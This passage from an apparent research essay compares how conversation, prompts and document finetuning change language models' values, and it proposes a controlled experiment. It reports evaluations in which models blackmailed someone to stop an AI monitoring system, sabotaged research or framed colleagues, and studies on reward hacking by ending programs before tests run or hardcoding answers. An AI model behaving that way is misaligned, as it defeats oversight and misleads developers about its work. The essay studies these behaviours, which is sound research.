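change = s · (rating after − rating before),

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive number means that the model moved away from its original side. GPT-5 moved by an average of 29 points in debate and Claude Sonnet 4 by 19, so the changes weren't trivial. But a model that goes from 80 to 50 scores 30 points without adopting the other side, and a model whose first ratings are extreme will tend to score above zero even if its second ratings are random.

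The behaviour measure is also fairly similar to the stated-belief measure, since in both the model describes what should happen in the same dilemma. In the published example, the model proposed a trial with a noise limit, volunteer marshals and an early finish, and the judge counted this as siding with the artists. The judge might have counted a somewhat stricter compromise as siding against them.

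Even so, the results for stated belief and behaviour differed. In debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour in 40 percent of cases and its stated belief in 25 percent. If both figures cover the same cases, its behaviour changed without a change in stated belief in at least 15 percent of them. The choice of technique affected stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on behaviour.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. This delay alone doesn't show that the models came to hold the new view more deeply. If a model's first decision about what to do was further from switching than its first statement, the same steady pressure would take longer to reverse the decision.

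In another experiment, six models read political books, up to 80,000 words at a time, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27 percent of its stated beliefs, and the other models changed between 7 and 18 percent. In a smaller follow-up on Grok 4, the researchers blanked out the sentences most related to each question. After conservative books, 83 to 90 percent of answers still changed, about the same as with the full text. A book's general outlook may therefore matter more than its arguments on a particular question, which would differ from how evidence changes a factual belief.

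For the political questions, the models acted through tools. In one case, a model working at a border checkpoint turned away an applicant who had no documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but it is weak evidence of that because the model was following an existing rule.

The study shows how many of a model's positions a conversation can change, but not how deeply the model holds the new ones. Geng and colleagues didn't argue for the model's original view after the persuasion to see whether it would return, and they had no model trained on the same arguments for comparison. They left internal representations and the duration of the changes to later research.

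### Persuasion or the effects of a long conversation

The study also had no control conversation on a neutral subject, so it can't show how much of the change came from persuasion. Some answers would probably have changed anyway. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 the same questions five times at a low-randomness setting, and both models answered more than half of them inconsistently. But the task was to predict which emoji belonged to a tweet, so the rate for moral questions may be different.

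Models also tend to become more agreeable as they talk. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports this for conversations between models, the setup Geng and colleagues used. The paper scored each message for several traits. Between the first three turns and turns 18 to 20, the agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the rebuttal score fell from 0.16 to 0.06. If each message is one turn, 20 turns is about ten rounds. Some of GPT-5's changed answers may therefore reflect a general drift towards agreement.

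Conversation seems to change a model's values less when no one is deliberately trying to persuade it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with given values in simulated conversations, and at most 6.4 percent of the characters drifted from their initial position. But a model may preserve a character's values better or worse than its own.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, tested whether a change of stance lasts. They asked three small models about 56 controversial claims, tried to persuade them of the opposite view, then repeated the question immediately afterwards and again after eight unrelated questions and answers. The table gives percentages, and the range covers five persuasion tactics.

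| Model | Changed and stayed changed, with a tactic | Changed and reverted, with a tactic | Changed and stayed changed, with no tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 63–69 | 21–24 | 52 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 42–46 | 3–7 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66–81 | 0–1 | 87 |

Most of the changes lasted, but persuasive technique seems to have caused only some of them, given the high figures in the last column. Llama 3.1 8B changed its stance most often when no tactic was used. The persuasive text also stayed in the conversation, and the eight exchanges were distractions rather than objections, so a stance that lasted through them may still be shallow.

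In a separate experiment, Jeong and colleagues found that persuading models on one subject changed how they carried out later, unrelated tasks. Web research, for example, took 56 percent longer. But models that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger effects, so a change in behaviour after persuasion doesn't necessarily mean the model has adopted the view.

A value in a system prompt can fade even when nobody argues against it. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes conversations in which researchers steered both the assistant and the user towards valuing power. When steered by a system prompt, the assistant moved towards power for the first three or four turns. By turn 7 it had moved back towards universalism (concern for the welfare of all), which it favoured by default. Among results on values, this is the closest parallel to the prompted model's return to the real Kansas result.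 But it happened in only one of several conditions, and with another of the four steering methods the assistant favoured power throughout.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are 2025 models, and the models that Jeong and colleagues tested are much smaller, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how easily the strongest models of late 2026 would change their positions.

### An attitude installed with documents

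Jose and Stastny came closest to installing a value with SDF. Their documents describe an invented "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm", in which developers welcome AI systems that find loopholes in their instructions and report them. The resulting model spoke well of reward hacking in general. It also approved of specific examples of cheating on coding problems when asked whether they were good behaviour.

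On average, the SDF model approved of the cheating more than an unaltered model did when its system prompt said cheating was acceptable. But during later training, the prompt limited emergent misalignment and SDF did not. Judging the two methods by stated approval would have led the researchers to expect SDF to work better.

Some of Jose and Stastny's tests may have measured beliefs about facts more than an attitude to cheating. They used the same 40 open questions for the sceptical instruction, the self-critique and the debate. One question was whether a standards body has published a standard on testing AI systems for loopholes, and another was whether leading laboratories run programmes to find them. A model could have kept to its answers because it believed an invented history of AI, without approving of cheating. Jose and Stastny used no probes.

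The attitude in the documents also didn't quite match the later training. The published sample document praises systems that point out loopholes to their developers. The training rewarded the model for ending a program before the tests ran, or for writing the expected answers into its code, and didn't require the model to report doing so. A model could sincerely hold the attitude in the documents and still represent these tricks as cheating. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about these specific tricks might have worked better.

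The documents even seem to have made behaviour worse. In one test, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of an AI monitoring system. The misbehaviour score rose from about 0 to about 0.9 after SDF, before any training on the coding problems. The next table leaves out this test so that it doesn't dominate the average.

| Model | Misbehaviour before it learned to cheat | Afterwards | Increase |
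|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| SDF model | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents were meant to break the model's association between reward hacking and misbehaviour, but Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened it. Mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary web text didn't remove the initial rise in misbehaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents did steer later training. They trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which Spec their documents described.

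### Teaching a model reasons

Anthropic's work on Claude gives better evidence that training can instil values that affect conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of conversation, and the table shows how often it misbehaved after each kind, averaged over the three dilemmas.

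| Training conversations | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

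The model learned little from training on close copies of the test without much reasoning. Adding reasons helped a great deal, but the model still did worse on a broader set of audits than the one trained to give advice. In the advice conversations the user has to make the decision, so the advice-trained model could not have copied its behaviour in the dilemmas from them, and its improvement there is evidence that the training generalised. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

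Researchers gave Claude a system prompt about its principles so that its answers would contain more ethical reasoning, then removed the prompt before training on those answers. The better conduct therefore came first from the prompt, and training moved it into the weights.

They also used SDF to teach Claude the contents of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. The training text included discussions of the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it.

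The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Jose and Stastny's later training, by contrast, rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

Some of their results point to shallow values. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on close copies of the dilemmas, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. This gap remained in Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what values its character should have without fully adopting them. The researchers did not argue with the trained models about their values or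 use probes.

Another result suggests that training a model to express an attitude in one way can lead it to express that attitude in other ways. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned reactions that expressed one of six beliefs based on a theory by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck. The models then chose the matching belief about 19 to 22 percentage points more often in areas the training had not covered, such as coping, memory and explanations of events.

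Training can therefore give a model a value that affects its behavior across many situations, but changing the weights doesn't guarantee this. A comparison between training and persuasion has to test how deeply the model holds the value in both cases, rather than assume that a trained value is deeply held.

### A matched experiment

One experiment could combine the conversations from Geng et al. with the tests from Slocum et al. Researchers could run it on an open model so that they can train the model and read its activations.

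1. *Choose a contested principle and measure the model's prior view.* One candidate is that officials should let a political protest go ahead if only their own delay has kept the organisers from getting a permit. The researchers write a few hundred cases that turn on this principle and ask about each several times in different words. This gives them both the model's usual view and its normal variation. A principle that the model endorses about a quarter of the time leaves room for change without conflicting with its firmest values.
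2. *Write one set of arguments.* It contains reasons, examples and replies to objections, but no new facts about the test cases. Otherwise the model could change its verdicts while keeping its values.
3. *Create four versions of the model.* The first has the arguments in its system prompt. The second goes through ten rounds of conversation with a persuader that uses the same arguments and responds to its objections. The third undergoes SDF on documents that make these arguments. The fourth receives no intervention. A fifth version, which has a ten-round conversation on a neutral subject, would show the effect of growing agreeableness.
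4. *Match the first three on stated endorsement.* If the persuaded model endorses the principle in 75 percent of cases, the researchers adjust the system prompt and the number of SDF documents until the other two do the same.
5. *Leave the context in place.* The system prompt or conversation stays there throughout the tests.
6. *Test depth.* All versions face the same indirect tasks, challenges, counter-arguments and probes.

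The matching in step 4 has to include the conversations in which persuasion failed. If the researchers kept only the successful ones, they would partly be selecting answers that endorsed the value by chance, and endorsement would fall on the next question even without a challenge. They should also match on more than one kind of question, because two models can appear to agree on one and differ on another. In the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to heads as the next outcome closely followed a written record of tosses (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) but barely changed with a stated probability (0.01). When Li and colleagues asked for an explicit estimate, the stated probability had much more effect than the record.

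The indirect tasks should require the model to act. For example, it could be an assistant in a town office, with tools for approving events and a target of keeping noise complaints low. A trade union's rally is missing a permit because the office has been slow. Nobody mentions free expression, and approving the rally would make the target harder to meet. Other tasks should involve a food festival with the same problem. The principle covers only political protests, so a model that also approves the festival may have become lenient about permits in general.

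The challenges should begin with a bare "Are you sure?" and then move to scripted counter-arguments of increasing strength, worded the same for every version. To test whether the old view is still there, the researchers could argue for the model's original position in some conversations and, with equally strong arguments, for a position it has never held in others, such as letting the neighbours vote on each protest. If the persuaded model returns to its original position much more readily than it adopts the one it never held, the original value has probably survived. This test replaces the check for a recovered fact.

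The probes' training labels can be the unaltered model's own verdicts on unrelated dilemmas, so nobody has to decide which verdicts are correct. Some training examples should have the model argue for an assigned side, so that the probe has to distinguish the model's usual judgement from what it is about to say.

A simple score for robustness is the share of the installed change that remains after a challenge. Let E be a version's endorsement of the principle and U that of the version with no intervention. Then

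retention = (E after − U after) / (E before − U before).

Suppose U is 25 percent before the counter-arguments and 20 percent after, and the persuaded model and the SDF model both start at 75 percent. If the persuaded model falls to 30 percent, its retention is (30 − 20) / (75 − 25) = 0.2. If the SDF model falls to 65 percent, its retention is 0.9. Subtracting U corrects for the effect the counter-arguments have on any model.

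The comparison needs more than one SDF model, because training runs differ. Jose and Stastny compared four or five runs per condition, treating each run as a single observation. That was enough to detect a large difference but might miss a small one.

### What the results would show

A ten-round conversation can show how deeply a model holds a value at that point, but not whether there is a limit to the depth that text in the context can produce. To find a limit, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with conversations of, for example, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 rounds, and with persuaders of different skill.

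| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Endorsement is high, but the persuaded model rarely acts on the principle and gives it up easily. Longer and better conversations don't help, while the SDF model does well. | A low ceiling |
| Depth increases with longer conversations and levels off close to that of the SDF model or of the model's original values. | A high ceiling |
| Depth is still increasing in the longest conversations. | No ceiling within the range tested |
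| The SDF model is as shallow as the persuaded one. | No conclusion about conversation in particular, because the value may resist both methods |

The tests may also give conflicting results. A persuaded model might act on the principle in every indirect task but abandon it at the first objection. That would resemble the results for prompted facts and support a low ceiling on robustness only. If the model held firm against weak objections but gave way to strong ones, researchers would need to compare how well it kept the principle with how well it kept its original values under equally strong objections, because a deeply held value can also yield to good arguments.

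The choice of principle also matters. A low ceiling for a principle that conflicts with the model's safety training might not apply to one about permits, just as SDF worked for the Kansas vote but failed for the law of gravity. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several principles, from ones the model is nearly undecided about to ones it firmly rejects, and plot retention against the strength of the model's prior view.
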